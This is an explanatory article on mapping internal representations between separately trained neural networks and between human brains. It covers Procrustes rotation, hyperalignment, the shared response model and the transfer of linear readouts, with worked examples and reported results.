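# Translating between neural networks and between brains: model stitching, relative representations and hyperalignment

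## Why does a readout trained on one network fail on another?

Hyperalignment, model stitching and relative representations are methods for translating the internal activity of one neural network, or one brain, into the terms of another. They are needed because two networks can learn the same task from the same data and reach the same accuracy, yet encode what they learned in numbers that do not match. Similarly, when two people look at the same picture, the fine patterns of activity in a given brain region differ between them. Neuroscientists developed hyperalignment to address this by mapping several brains into one common space, and machine-learning researchers arrived at closely related tools for artificial networks.

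### Layers, activation vectors and readouts

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and passes the result on. The result has one entry for each unit (or neuron) in the layer, and the whole list is the layer's activation vector for that input. A layer with 512 units therefore turns each photograph into a point in 512-dimensional space. The layer's representation of a set of photographs is the set of their points.

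Functional MRI measures brain activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. *An overview of functional alignment in artificial and biological neural networks* (DuPre and Poline, 2019) represents each voxel the same way it represents each unit of a network, with one number for every moment of recording.

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps, using the examples in shuffled order. A random number generator, initialized with a number called the seed, determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing only the seed produces different final weights.

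A readout is a fixed function that turns an activation vector into a score for some concept. It is usually a weighted sum of the units' activations, perhaps plus a constant, and a readout for cats might classify the input as a cat if the total is above zero. A readout trained on labelled examples is called a probe. Probes take little compute to train, but each one needs labels, and its weights refer to the units of one particular network.

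In *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, Bhatta, King and Bowyer (2025) trained the same face-recognition network ten times with the same data and settings. For their larger convolutional network, average accuracy on five standard benchmarks was 97.49 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.04 points across the ten trainings. They then ran two photographs of one person through two different trainings of the network and compared the resulting vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. The scores were typically lower than those a single network gives to photographs of two different people. Bhatta and colleagues regard this as a security feature, since a stolen face vector becomes useless once the operator switches to another training of the network. The same mismatch makes it hard to reuse a readout on a network it wasn't trained on.

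### The same picture, turned

The mismatch looks easier to fix in a space small enough to draw. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits several times from scratch. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, in this case two, and rebuilds the image from them. Each training run produced nearly the same cloud of points, with the same digits next to one another, but at a different angle.

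The same pattern appears in larger spaces. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) compared five training runs of a high-dimensional autoencoder by projecting each run's space onto the two directions along which its points vary most. The five plots looked almost alike, but they no longer lined up when Maiorca used the first space's directions for all five.

Suppose network A has two units and represents "cat" with the activation vector (2, 0) and "dog" with (0, 1). A readout with weights (1, −1) scores the cat at 2 and the dog at −1, so a threshold at zero separates them. Network B has the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, so cat is (0, 2) and dog is (−1, 0). The old readout now scores the cat at −2 and the dog at −1, so it misclassifies the cat as a dog and ranks it below the actual dog.

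Network B has lost no information, though. Rotating the readout by the same 90 degrees changes its weights to (1, 1), which again score the cat at 2 and the dog at −1. The old readout failed because its weights were tied to axes that had rotated.

### Why training leaves the axes open

Training optimizes a network's outputs, and many different sets of internal activations can produce the same outputs. For example, if two units in a layer are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes exactly the same function.

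*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes how a layer's activations can change without changing the network's output. Write the activations as a matrix X, with one row per input, and the weights of the next layer as W. For any invertible matrix A, (XA)(A⁻¹W) equals XW, so the next layer can undo the change completely. The transformed network would work equally well, but this doesn't show that training would ever produce it. If the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussian numbers, then training on activations under a fixed rotation gives the same distribution of training runs as training on the original activations. Stretching some directions more than others does alter the course of training. A rotation is therefore the difference we should most expect between networks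 trained from different seeds.

Real networks complicate this, because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately and so gives the axes a special role. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) tested this on a trained image classifier by randomly rotating the early layers, freezing them, and retraining the rest. Retraining could not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell about as far as if the frozen layers had never been trained. Individual units therefore matter within a network, but the evidence is mixed on whether separately trained networks learn the same ones. *Convergent Learning* (2015) tried to pair the units of such networks one to one, and found a shared core along with some rare features that only one network had learned. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that image networks trained from different seeds are more similar along their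 own axes than along arbitrary ones. A readout needs much closer agreement than this, because it assigns a particular weight to every unit.

### Three families of maps

Using a readout on another network requires a map between the two networks' activation vectors. Three nested families of maps matter most. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues these and a few others by what they preserve.

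| Family | What it does to an activation vector | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling of units (permutation) | Puts the same numbers in a different order | Distances, angles, and each unit's own pattern of responses |
| Orthogonal map | Rotates the space, with or without reflection | Distances and angles |
| Affine map | Multiplies by any matrix, then adds a constant vector | Straight lines stay straight, but distances and angles generally change |

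A readout can keep the same scores even when distances and angles change, provided its weights are adjusted. If a third network doubles the first unit of network A, cat becomes (4, 0) and dog stays at (0, 1). The distance between them grows from √5 to √17, but a readout with weights (½, −1) still gives scores of 2 and −1. In general, if an invertible matrix W maps the first network's activation vectors to the second's, multiplying the readout's weights by the transposed inverse of W preserves its scores. For an orthogonal map, the transposed inverse is W itself, which is why turning the weights along with the vectors worked above.

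Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, used this formula to move linear probes between separately trained networks without further training, and they list ways this can fail. The map may shrink some directions so strongly that its inverse magnifies small errors. It may fit the inputs used to estimate it but fail on others, or the concept may depend on something the map does not preserve. In the extreme case, an affine map flattens a direction completely, and the information the readout used from that direction is lost.

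### Finding the rotation

In practice the angle is unknown, but a researcher can estimate it by showing both networks the same inputs and recording each network's activation vector for every input. The first network's vectors form the rows of a matrix X, and the second's form the rows of Y, in the same order. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that minimizes the sum of squared differences between XQ and Y.

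The solution, which *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) credits to Peter Schönemann, takes three steps:

1. Multiply the paired data matrices to get M = XᵀY. Each entry of M records how strongly one unit of the first network goes together with one unit of the second.
2. Take the singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ. This splits M into an orthogonal map, a stretch along the axes (the singular values in S), and another orthogonal map.
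3. Drop the singular values and keep Q = UVᵀ.

Because Q changes no lengths, the squared error equals a constant minus twice the trace of QᵀM (the sum of its diagonal entries). The error is therefore smallest when this trace is largest. Substituting the decomposition turns it into the trace of ZS, where Z = VᵀQᵀU is also orthogonal. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is largest when Z is the identity matrix, which means Q = UVᵀ.

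For the cat and the dog, M has rows (0, 4) and (−1, 0), and its singular values are 4 and 1. Replacing both singular values with 1 gives a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This matrix is the 90-degree turn, which sends (2, 0) to (0, 2) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0).

Before fitting a rotation to real data, researchers subtract each unit's average, because a rotation cannot correct a shift. The two layers must also have the same number of units, so *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) pads the shorter vectors with zeros.

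### Why the map needs new inputs

A map that fits its training data well may still be worthless. In two dimensions a linear map has four adjustable numbers, so it can send the cat and dog vectors of network A to any two targets, including the activations of a network that has learned nothing. The same holds in 512 dimensions with 512 or fewer inputs, provided that no input's vector is a weighted sum of the others. Orthogonal maps are more constrained, but too few pairs still leave them undetermined. DuPre and Poline put the minimum at one sample per unit or voxel, and note that brain-imaging studies rarely have that many unless they cover only a small region. The only safe check is to fit the map on some inputs and test it on others.

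Rubab and colleagues fitted maps between face-recognition networks on 70 percent of the people in a collection and tested them on the other 30 percent. Their closest pair of networks differed in both training data and training objective, which makes the task harder than if only the seed differed. Without a map, the right person was the best match in 0.57 percent of searches on one set of frontal photographs. After a Procrustes rotation, this rose to 98.53 percent. Such a high success rate on unseen people cannot come from overfitting, but the searches compared whole vectors, so they do not measure a readout for a single concept.

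For another pair of networks in the same experiments, an unconstrained linear map beat the rotation on new people from the same collection, by 83.72 to 77.99 percent. But when Rubab and colleagues fitted both maps on that collection and tested them on a different one, made up of news photographs, the rotation won by 94.51 to 89.28 percent. Part of what the linear map had learned was evidently specific to the first collection. The rotation did much worse than the linear map between two general-purpose image networks with very different training, finding the right person in only 11.52 percent of searches, against 63.64 percent.

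### Geometry, and what it leaves open

Comparing two networks' representational geometries can show in advance whether a rotation could work. A network's representational geometry is the pattern of similarities between its activation vectors for every pair of inputs, which can be written as a square table. If similarity is measured with dot products, the table is the matrix XXᵀ, and a rotation Q leaves it unchanged because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. In the example, networks A and B both have 4 for cat with cat, 1 for dog with dog and 0 for cat with dog. Conversely, if two layers of equal width produce identical tables for the same inputs, some orthogonal map takes one set of vectors exactly onto the other.

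Such tables make it possible to compare two systems without matching individual units. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this kind of measuring from bridging, which brings two systems into a shared space. Moving a readout from one system to another requires bridging, because a high similarity score indicates that a good map between them may exist but does not provide the map.

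There is also no guarantee that a good map exists. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two networks can behave alike and still have dissimilar representations, and in practice two systems' tables of similarities never agree exactly. A rotation or an affine map then preserves only some of the information the readout used. One can express the result as retention, which is the translated readout's performance above chance as a share of what a readout trained directly on the target achieves. For every method of translating between networks or between brains, we need to ask what one must know about both systems to transfer a readout, and how much of its performance is retained.

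## How does hyperalignment bring different brains into one space?

Hyperalignment starts from recordings of several people who experienced the same stimuli in the same order. It produces an orthogonal map for each person that carries their activity patterns into a common space. *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method for the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain whose activity depends on what kind of object a person is looking at, such as a face, an animal or a house.

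### Why matching brains by anatomy blurs them

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels, which change a few seconds after neurons become active. A voxel is usually a cube about 3 mm wide and contains a very large number of neurons.

To compare people, researchers usually warp each brain onto a standard template so that the folds line up, then treat voxels in the same position as equivalent. This works for large-scale structure. For example, most people have an area that responds more to faces than to objects, and it lies in roughly the same place. Feilong, Nastase and colleagues (2018) note in *Reliable individual differences in fine-grained cortical functional architecture*, however, that the position of such areas can differ by millimetres or even centimetres. Finer distinctions, such as between a monkey's face and a dog's, depend on small-scale patterns of stronger and weaker voxels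 that differ from person to person. A better template would not solve this problem, because warping keeps neighbouring points next to each other and so can't match two patterns that have the same elements in a different arrangement.

*A computational model of shared fine-scale structure in the human connectome* (Guntupalli, Feilong and Haxby, 2018) measured how much detail anatomical matching loses, using brain recordings of 11 people watching a film. It described each voxel by its connectivity profile, which lists the correlations between its activity over time and that of every other voxel. After anatomical matching, the correlation between one person's profile and the other people's average profile was only 0.005 higher at the same position than at a position 3 mm away. After a version of hyperalignment fitted to connectivity, the difference was 0.21. Neighbouring voxels therefore have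 different connectivity profiles, and people share these differences, but anatomical matching had hidden almost all of them.

### The algorithm

In the 2011 study, 21 people watched the action film *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in a scanner that recorded their brain activity every three seconds. Haxby and colleagues selected 500 voxels in each hemisphere, favouring those whose activity over time was similar between people, and aligned the two hemispheres separately. Each person's data for one hemisphere form a matrix with 2,205 rows, one per time point, and 500 columns, one per voxel. Each row is an activation vector, and the rows in order trace a path through a 500-dimensional space. The method assumes that this path has nearly the same shape in everyone, but that the axes point in different directions from one person to another.

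The alignment then goes as follows:

1. Standardize each voxel's activity, which sets its average over time to zero.
2. Pick one person arbitrarily as the first reference.
3. Rotate a second person's path onto the reference by Procrustes alignment. Average the two paths moment by moment, and use the average as the new reference.
4. Rotate a third person's path onto the new reference, average again, and continue until everyone has had a turn.
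5. Go back to the original data and rotate every person's path onto the reference that step 4 produced. Then average all the rotated paths with equal weight.
6. Fit a final orthogonal map from each person's original data to this average, and keep these maps.

Step 5 is needed because the running average weights people unequally. Each update gives half the weight to the newest person and half to everyone before them combined. After 21 people, the last person accounts for half of the reference and the first for less than a millionth. In step 5 of the 2018 version of the algorithm, Guntupalli and colleagues also exclude each person's data from the average they rotate it onto.

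Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, write person i's data as Bᵢ and that person's map as Rᵢ. The group mean M is the average of all the transformed matrices BᵢRᵢ, and the goal is to make the total distance between each BᵢRᵢ and M as small as possible. With squared distances, the quantity to minimize is

Σᵢ ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖², where M = (1/N) Σᵢ BᵢRᵢ.

No formula solves for the maps and M at once, because the best maps depend on M and M depends on the maps. But with M fixed, finding each Rᵢ is an ordinary Procrustes problem, and with the maps fixed, the best M is the average of the rotated data, so the algorithm alternates between rotating and averaging. The maps have to be orthogonal because, if they could shrink the data, sending everyone's activity to zero would minimize the distance.

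The solution is not unique. Rotating the whole common space by another orthogonal matrix Q turns each BᵢRᵢ into BᵢRᵢQ and M into MQ but leaves every distance unchanged, so an axis of the common space means little by itself. The result also depends on the order in which people are aligned. In *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information*, Andreella, Finos and Lindquist (2022) aligned 31 film viewers in 100 random orders, and the accuracy of identifying film segments across people varied with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The order matters little if the goal is only to decode brain activity, but it matters more for interpreting an individual map.

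Each map consists only of weights, so researchers can apply it to any later recording from the same voxels, including responses to stimuli not used in the alignment. The transpose Rᵢᵀ maps the common space back to person i's voxels, so an activation vector b from person 1 becomes bR₁R₂ᵀ in person 2's voxels. A readout with weights w in the common space has weights Rᵢw in person i's voxels, because (BᵢRᵢ)w equals Bᵢ(Rᵢw).

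In *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* (2018), Van Uden, Nastase and colleagues mapped 17 people's responses to a nature documentary into the common space, and from there into an eighteenth person's brain. They then used the mapped responses to train a model to predict activity at each location in that brain from words describing the scenes.

### How many dimensions the common space needs

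Joining the two hemispheres gives a common space of 1,000 dimensions, far more than the shared information requires. To find out how many were needed, Haxby and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the group's average response to the film. This rotates the axes so that the first captures the most variation, the second captures the most of what remains, and so on. They kept only the first few components and tested how well they could identify what one person was watching from other people's data.

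Accuracy was still rising at 20 components, but with 35 it roughly matched the accuracy with all 1,000 dimensions. In picking out 18-second film segments, each from more than 1,000 alternatives, accuracy was 68.3 percent with 35 components and 70.6 percent with all dimensions. For still pictures of faces, objects and animals, the two accuracies were within a percentage point of each other.

The number 35 depends on the film, the brain region and the scanner's resolution, so it isn't a count of the concepts the region represents. Narrower sets of stimuli needed fewer dimensions: twelve components were enough for seven categories of faces and objects, and nine were enough for six animal species. The two sets of components differed. Those derived from the animal pictures identified the animals with 73.9 percent accuracy, compared with 55.0 percent for those derived from the faces and objects.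 According to the 2020 paper, models with fewer dimensions can sometimes perform even better, including the shared response model, which fixes a small number of dimensions in advance.

The 35-dimensional space also preserves the well-known areas of the ventral temporal cortex. A single direction in it separates faces from objects, and mapping this direction back into a person's voxels picks out an area that closely matches the face area found in that person's own scans. But the finer patterns within the area, which distinguish human faces from animal faces and even shoes from chairs, require the other dimensions.

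### Why the stimulus should be a film

Ten of the 21 people had also looked at still pictures of the seven face and object categories, and the other 11 had looked at pictures of the six animal species. So Haxby and colleagues could fit the maps to the pictures instead of the film and compare the results.

| Test, and the pictures used for fitting | Accuracy with maps fitted to the film | Accuracy with maps fitted to the pictures |
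|---|---|---|
| Film segments (faces and objects) | 65.8% | 17.6% |
| Film segments (animals) | 74.9% | 28.3% |
| Face and object categories (faces and objects) | 63.9% | 62.9% |
| Animal species (animals) | 68.0% | 76.2% |

The maps fitted to pictures worked well on new data from the same experiment, and for animals they worked better than the maps fitted to the film. The picture-based maps failed on data from the film because they had aligned only a small part of the space.

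This is because the Procrustes solution depends on the product XᵀY of the two people's data matrices, which sums one contribution from each pair of matching activation vectors. Seven categories supply at most seven distinct average patterns, so apart from noise this product has at most seven nonzero singular values. In a 500-dimensional space, that leaves at least 493 directions with no signal to determine their orientation. The algorithm still returns a complete rotation, but noise determines it in those directions, so a readout that relies on them will fail in another brain.

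A film evokes many more brain states, but the maps still need a lot of data. Accuracy reached its maximum only with about 1,700 time points, or 85 minutes of film. This is more than three time points per voxel, while DuPre and Poline give a minimum of one. Successive moments of a film also resemble each other, so there are fewer independent samples than time points.

To test whether the film works only because it contains faces and animals, Haxby and colleagues removed every scene with a monkey, dog, insect or bird, along with the 30 seconds after it, and fitted the common space again. Accuracy on the still pictures hardly changed, going from 64.8 to 65.0 percent for faces and objects and from 67.6 to 67.1 percent for animals. The alignment therefore generalizes to things that were not in the footage used to fit it.

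Film also evokes more distinctive activity than still pictures. Single scans from the film could be identified with 74.5 percent accuracy, compared with 32.5 percent for single scans from the face and object experiment and 14 percent for guessing. Haxby and colleagues suggest in their 2020 paper that this is because films hold people's attention, engage hearing, language, memory and social understanding along with vision, and let viewers form expectations about what comes next. Conventional experiments shuffle their trials, which makes such expectations useless. These reasons are plausible, but films and still pictures differ in all these ways at once, so the comparison doesn't show which matters most.

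Researchers now commonly fit hyperalignment maps on brain responses to a film and then apply them to data from a different experiment. *Attention Selectively Reshapes the Geometry of Distributed Semantic Representation*, for example, used maps fitted on responses to a nature documentary and test data from a separate experiment with 20 conditions.

### From one region to the whole cortex

Within a region, hyperalignment allows any voxel to contribute to any dimension of the common space. If it did the same across the whole cortex, it could match one person's visual cortex with another's prefrontal cortex. The recordings that Guntupalli and colleagues used also have far too few time points to determine a rotation of the whole space, with only 2,662 for 54,034 voxels.

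Searchlight hyperalignment avoids both problems by working on small overlapping discs of cortex, called searchlights. Guntupalli and colleagues first matched the brains by anatomy. They then placed discs with a radius of 20 mm around 20,484 points, spaced about 3 mm apart, and kept the 70 percent of voxels in each disc whose activity was most similar between people. This left an average of 235 voxels per disc. Running the algorithm inside each disc gave every person 20,484 orthogonal maps. The researchers padded each map with zeros until it covered all 54,034 voxels, then added each person's maps together.

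This keeps information close to where it started. Two voxels more than about 4 cm apart never share a disc, so the weight connecting them is zero. In the final map, 98.7 percent of the weights are zero. Nearby voxels share many discs, and the weight connecting them is the sum of their weights from each disc.

The drawback is that a sum of orthogonal maps is usually not orthogonal. Suppose one disc's map leaves the pattern (x, y) unchanged and another's turns it into (x, −y). Each map preserves all distances, but their sum sends the pattern to (2x, 0), so the second coordinate is lost. Adding the maps strengthens the directions on which they are similar and weakens the others.

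Andreella and colleagues object to this loss of orthogonality and to the lack of a clear rule for choosing the discs' radius. Their alternative builds anatomy into the Procrustes step. Before taking the singular value decomposition, they add a matrix kF to the product of the person's data and the group mean. The entry of F for two voxels is e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance between them, so the alignment favors matching nearby voxels. With k at zero this is ordinary Procrustes alignment, and as k grows the map approaches the identity, which amounts to matching by anatomy alone. The solution no longer depends on the order of the people. However, in two of the three regions they tested on film data, standard hyperalignment was more accurate with its best ordering.

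Another option is to divide the cortex into regions that do not overlap and align each one separately, which keeps every regional map orthogonal. Haxby and colleagues (2020) warn that this may be too restrictive, because shared patterns often cross the borders between areas. But *An empirical evaluation of functional alignment using inter-subject decoding* (Bazeille, DuPre and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches across the whole brain and found that separate regions gave more accurate decoding than searchlights and took much less computation.

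### When alignment can change a region's geometry

A rotation within one region cannot make two people's representational geometries more alike, because it leaves each person's table of similarities as it was. (Tables of correlations can shift slightly, because a correlation first subtracts each pattern's average across voxels, and rotation does not preserve that average.)

Searchlight hyperalignment can change the table because it moves activity across a region's borders. Suppose one person's region contains a voxel that responds to cats and another that responds to dogs, but in a second person the dog voxel lies just outside the border. The activation vectors for cat and dog are (2, 0) and (0, 1) in the first person, but (2, 0) and (0, 0) in the second. No rotation of the second person's two voxels can recover the response to dogs. A disc that extends beyond the border includes the missing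 voxel, and its map can bring the response into the region.

Hyperalignment has a substantial effect in real brains. Guntupalli and colleagues fitted searchlight maps on one half of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and tested them on the other. For each person and region, they calculated the similarity between the activity patterns at every pair of moments, more than 800,000 pairs, and correlated these similarities with the average of the other people's. Across 24 regions, the mean correlation was 0.210 after anatomical alignment and 0.322 after hyperalignment, a rise of 53 percent. Haxby and colleagues report average rises across the cortex of 46 to 75 percent in two film studies. One used the same brain recordings as Guntupalli and colleagues, and the other was the documentary study by Van Uden and colleagues, so all these results come from two groups of viewers.

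Some of the gain may come from filtering, since the summed maps give less weight to activity that people do not share. Guntupalli and colleagues tested this for connectivity profiles by using a different reference brain for each person, which kept the filtering but undid the alignment. The correlation between people was 0.15 with anatomical alignment, 0.22 with filtering alone and 0.67 with full hyperalignment fitted to connectivity. Filtering explained only a small part of that gain, but the test did not show how much it contributed to the gain in representational geometry.

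### Shared information and lasting individual differences

Results like these led Haxby and colleagues to conclude in 2020 that brains share the information a region contains, while the tuning of individual locations (what each one responds to) is changeable and secondary. By information they mean the relationships among activation vectors, or representational geometry. If a rotation fitted to two people's responses to one half of a film also aligns their responses to the other half, their geometries must be similar.

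Position on the cortex still matters. In the 2011 study, anatomical matching alone identified 32.0 percent of the film segments, compared with less than 1 percent by chance. Some of the variation in tuning between people may also come from the measurement, since the scanner's grid divides each person's cortex differently. And because each voxel pools the activity of many neurons, a mismatch between two people's voxels does not show that their individual neurons respond to different things.

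It is also unclear how closely the geometries agree. If they were identical, strict rotations would be enough to align them. Haxby and colleagues report that methods which mostly preserve geometry tend to generalize better to new data, but that loosening this requirement slightly can improve accuracy. When Andreella and colleagues tried a loosened method on film data from three regions, the best setting was the strict rotation.

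Feilong and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that people differ in more than the arrangement of their patterns. They built a common space from 11 people and fitted maps for 20 others on the first half of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. They then split the second half into two parts and, for each small area of cortex, measured how similar every pair of people was in each part. If the differences left after hyperalignment were only noise, the pairs most alike in the first part would be no more alike than other pairs in the second.

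The pattern of who resembled whom became more consistent after hyperalignment. The correlation between the two parts rose from 0.540 to 0.693 for similarity in activity over time, and from 0.472 to 0.601 for similarity in representational geometry. Most of the improvement was in the fine patterns. The correlation rose only from 0.496 to 0.528 for the average activity of each area, but from 0.415 to 0.660 for what remained after subtracting that average. Both parts came from the same scanning session, so steady differences between people in attention or signal quality could account for some of this consistency. To the extent that the differences in geometry are real, they limit how well any rotation within a region can match one person's activity to another's.

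## Do networks trained from different seeds differ only by a rotation?

Testing whether two systems differ only by a rotation is easier in artificial networks than in brains, because a researcher can record every unit without scanner noise, train as many copies as the budget allows, and change only the seed between them. An early test, from 2018, used the shared response model (SRM), a method from brain imaging that is closely related to hyperalignment but can work with far fewer dimensions.

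### The shared response model

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model*, start from the same kind of data as hyperalignment, namely recordings of several people who follow the same film or story. Write person i's data as a matrix Xᵢ with one row per voxel and one column per time point, which is the transpose of the layout used for hyperalignment above. The model is

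Xᵢ = WᵢS + Eᵢ.

S is the shared response, and each of its k rows is a time course common to everyone. Wᵢ is specific to person i, and each of its k columns is the pattern over that person's voxels that goes with one of the time courses. Eᵢ is the activity that the model doesn't explain.

To fit the model, one minimizes the total squared error

Σᵢ ‖Xᵢ − WᵢS‖², subject to WᵢᵀWᵢ = I.

The constraint makes the columns of each Wᵢ orthonormal, so every pattern has length one and is at right angles to the others. Chen and colleagues treat this as a computational convenience, because they see no reason to think the brain's important response patterns are orthogonal. As in hyperalignment, the algorithm alternates between updating the common response S and the maps Wᵢ. With the maps fixed, the best S is the average of WᵢᵀXᵢ over all people. With S fixed, finding each Wᵢ is a Procrustes problem, solved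 by decomposing XᵢSᵀ.

A little algebra shows where the two methods differ. Because the columns of Wᵢ are orthonormal,

‖Xᵢ − WᵢS‖² = ‖WᵢᵀXᵢ − S‖² + (‖Xᵢ‖² − ‖WᵢᵀXᵢ‖²).

Hyperalignment minimizes only the first term on the right, the distance between a person's mapped activity and the common response. The bracket measures the activity that falls outside the person's k patterns. If k equals the number of voxels, no activity falls outside them, so the bracket is zero and the two methods have the same objective.

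With a smaller k, the bracket becomes essential. Suppose that k is 1 and everyone has one voxel whose activity never changes. If every Wᵢ selects that voxel, the shared response and the first term are both zero, so the brains match perfectly. The bracket penalizes this solution because it leaves all the real activity unexplained. Chen and colleagues saw a similar failure in recordings of people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. When they minimized only the first term with a small k, accuracy at classifying pictures fell as the training error fell.

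Reducing k filters out noise and activity that people do not share. Chen and colleagues tested this with data from 16 people who watched an episode of *Sherlock*. They split the people into two groups, fitted a separate SRM to each group on half of the episode, and rotated one group's shared response onto the other's. They needed this rotation because S, like hyperalignment's common space, is unique only up to an orthogonal map. They then correlated the two groups' average responses to the other half. With k set to 813, the number of voxels in the region, the correlation was about as high as after anatomical matching with 6 mm of blurring. With k set to 50, it was 33 percent higher. A higher correlation does not mean more information, because a space with a single very reliable dimension might give the highest correlation and still be useless for most readouts.

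SRM translates a readout with weights r on person j's voxels into WᵢWⱼᵀr on person i's voxels. Multiplying by Wⱼᵀ keeps only the part of r that lies within person j's k patterns. It discards the rest, however similar the two brains are. But SRM makes it easy to add a person who has seen the same film. This requires only one new map, fitted with S held fixed, and the new person can have a different number of voxels from everyone else.

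### Forty networks in one shared space

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, used networks in place of people and images in place of the film. They trained 40 networks. Ten small convolutional networks (ConvNets) and ten deeper ResNet18s were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ten more of each on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Each ConvNet had three layers before its output layer, and they examined nine of the 18 layers in each ResNet18. They recorded activations for images outside the training data, fitted the SRM maps on some of these images and tested them on the others. They set k to the number of units, so every map was a full orthogonal map.

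Lu and colleagues also proved that two networks with identical tables of similarities can differ only by an orthogonal map. Let the columns of A be the first network's activation vectors, scaled to length one, and write its singular value decomposition as A = UDVᵀ. The table of similarities is AᵀA = VD²Vᵀ, because UᵀU is the identity matrix. The table therefore determines D and V (as long as no two singular values are equal, and apart from signs that U can absorb) but not U, so a second network with the same table can differ only in its U. If we set S = DVᵀ as the shared response, each network's U is the map between S and that network's activations.

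*When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves an approximate version of the result, which suits real networks better. If two models give nearly the same dot product for every pair of inputs, some orthogonal map brings their vectors close together.

Before alignment, similarities between the activation vectors of two trained networks had no meaningful structure. After alignment, they looked much like the similarities within a single network, and the resemblance grew during training. In the last hidden layer of the ConvNets, SRM explained 91 percent of the variance in the test activations for CIFAR-10 and 89 percent for CIFAR-100. It explained less in the early ConvNet layers and in ResNet18. Lu and colleagues suggest that early layers and larger networks have more freedom to learn genuinely different representations.

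Their conclusion that the networks' geometry is the same is fair for the last layer of a small ConvNet, but too strong for the rest. The last hidden layer is also where the task constrains a network most. The output layer must separate the classes with weighted sums, which encourages the activation vectors to form one cluster per class, and a rotation that lines up the cluster centres could explain most of the variance by itself. A readout for "car" would then transfer well, but a readout for which way the car is facing depends on differences within a cluster, and these could fall largely in the remaining 9 percent of the variance.

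A year later, DuPre and Poline compared two methods from brain research, Procrustes alignment and SRM, with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which was then more popular in machine learning. CCA finds a weighted sum of one network's units and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds another pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Since correlation ignores scale, a match between tiny fluctuations counts as much as a match between the main signals, and in fMRI the tiny fluctuations may be shared noise. DuPre and Poline also warn that if a researcher tunes SRM's k until transfer works best, the map improves but the final score no longer simply measures how similar the two systems were.

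### One space for many models

Several groups have since used generalized Procrustes analysis, the statistical method behind hyperalignment, to build common spaces for networks that differ in much more than their seeds. The networks' layers have different widths, so the groups either pad the shorter vectors with zeros or first reduce every network to the same number of principal components.

In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) aligned five small language models from different organizations in a common space. Four were transformers, the design behind most language models, and the fifth was Mamba, which processes text differently. To test the alignment, they mapped one model's activation vector for a new text into the common space and checked whether the nearest of another model's vectors belonged to the same text. In *Barycentric alignment for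 instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) applied the same kind of test to 21 image classifiers and, separately, to 12 language models.

| Common space | Items to choose from | Chance | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and colleagues, final layer | 32 texts | 3.1% | 91–93% on average |
| Gabriel and colleagues, middle layers | 32 texts | 3.1% | 26–40% on average |
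| Saha and colleagues, image classifiers | 5,000 images | 0.02% | 64–87%, depending on the model |
| Saha and colleagues, language models | 300 texts | 0.33% | 55–97%, depending on the model |

At the final layer, the common space of Gabriel and colleagues also did better than separate linear maps fitted to each pair of models (82 to 85 percent of texts correctly matched by the linear maps). This is to be expected, because each map had up to four million parameters but was fitted on only 128 texts. More strikingly, the linear maps did better in the middle layers despite having so little data, matching 56 to 67 percent of texts correctly. Gabriel and colleagues take this to mean that the middle layers are more specific to each model.

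The way Gabriel and colleagues summarized each text may also have contributed. They averaged the activations over all of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) left out the first token because its activations were orders of magnitude larger than the others' in most of the 12 language models they studied. Gabriel and colleagues kept it, and in the middle layers of their four transformers, two principal components carried at least 98 percent of the variance. Procrustes alignment minimizes squared error, so it would have fitted those two directions and nearly ignored the rest. The finer geometry of the middle layers could therefore be more similar than the retrieval scores suggest.

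The inputs used for fitting matter here, as they did for brains, where maps fitted to still pictures failed on a film. Gabriel and colleagues fitted their space to ordinary prose and tested it on other kinds of text, ten items at a time. Accuracy was 90 percent for commands and lists but only 30 percent for mathematical expressions, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In a separate comparison, adding program code and non-English text to the fitting data raised accuracy on new examples of both from 45 to 84 percent and lowered it by only two points on the original categories.

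Retrieval accuracy can be high even when models disagree considerably along individual dimensions. In the common space of Saha and colleagues, the image classifiers found the right image among 5,000 most of the time, yet the average correlation between models along a single dimension was only between 0.35 and 0.53. Retrieval still works because it combines evidence from hundreds of dimensions. A readout gives one score along one direction, so errors in that direction directly affect the score. The average correlation gives weak dimensions the same weight as strong ones, so a readout along a strong direction might do better than these correlations imply.

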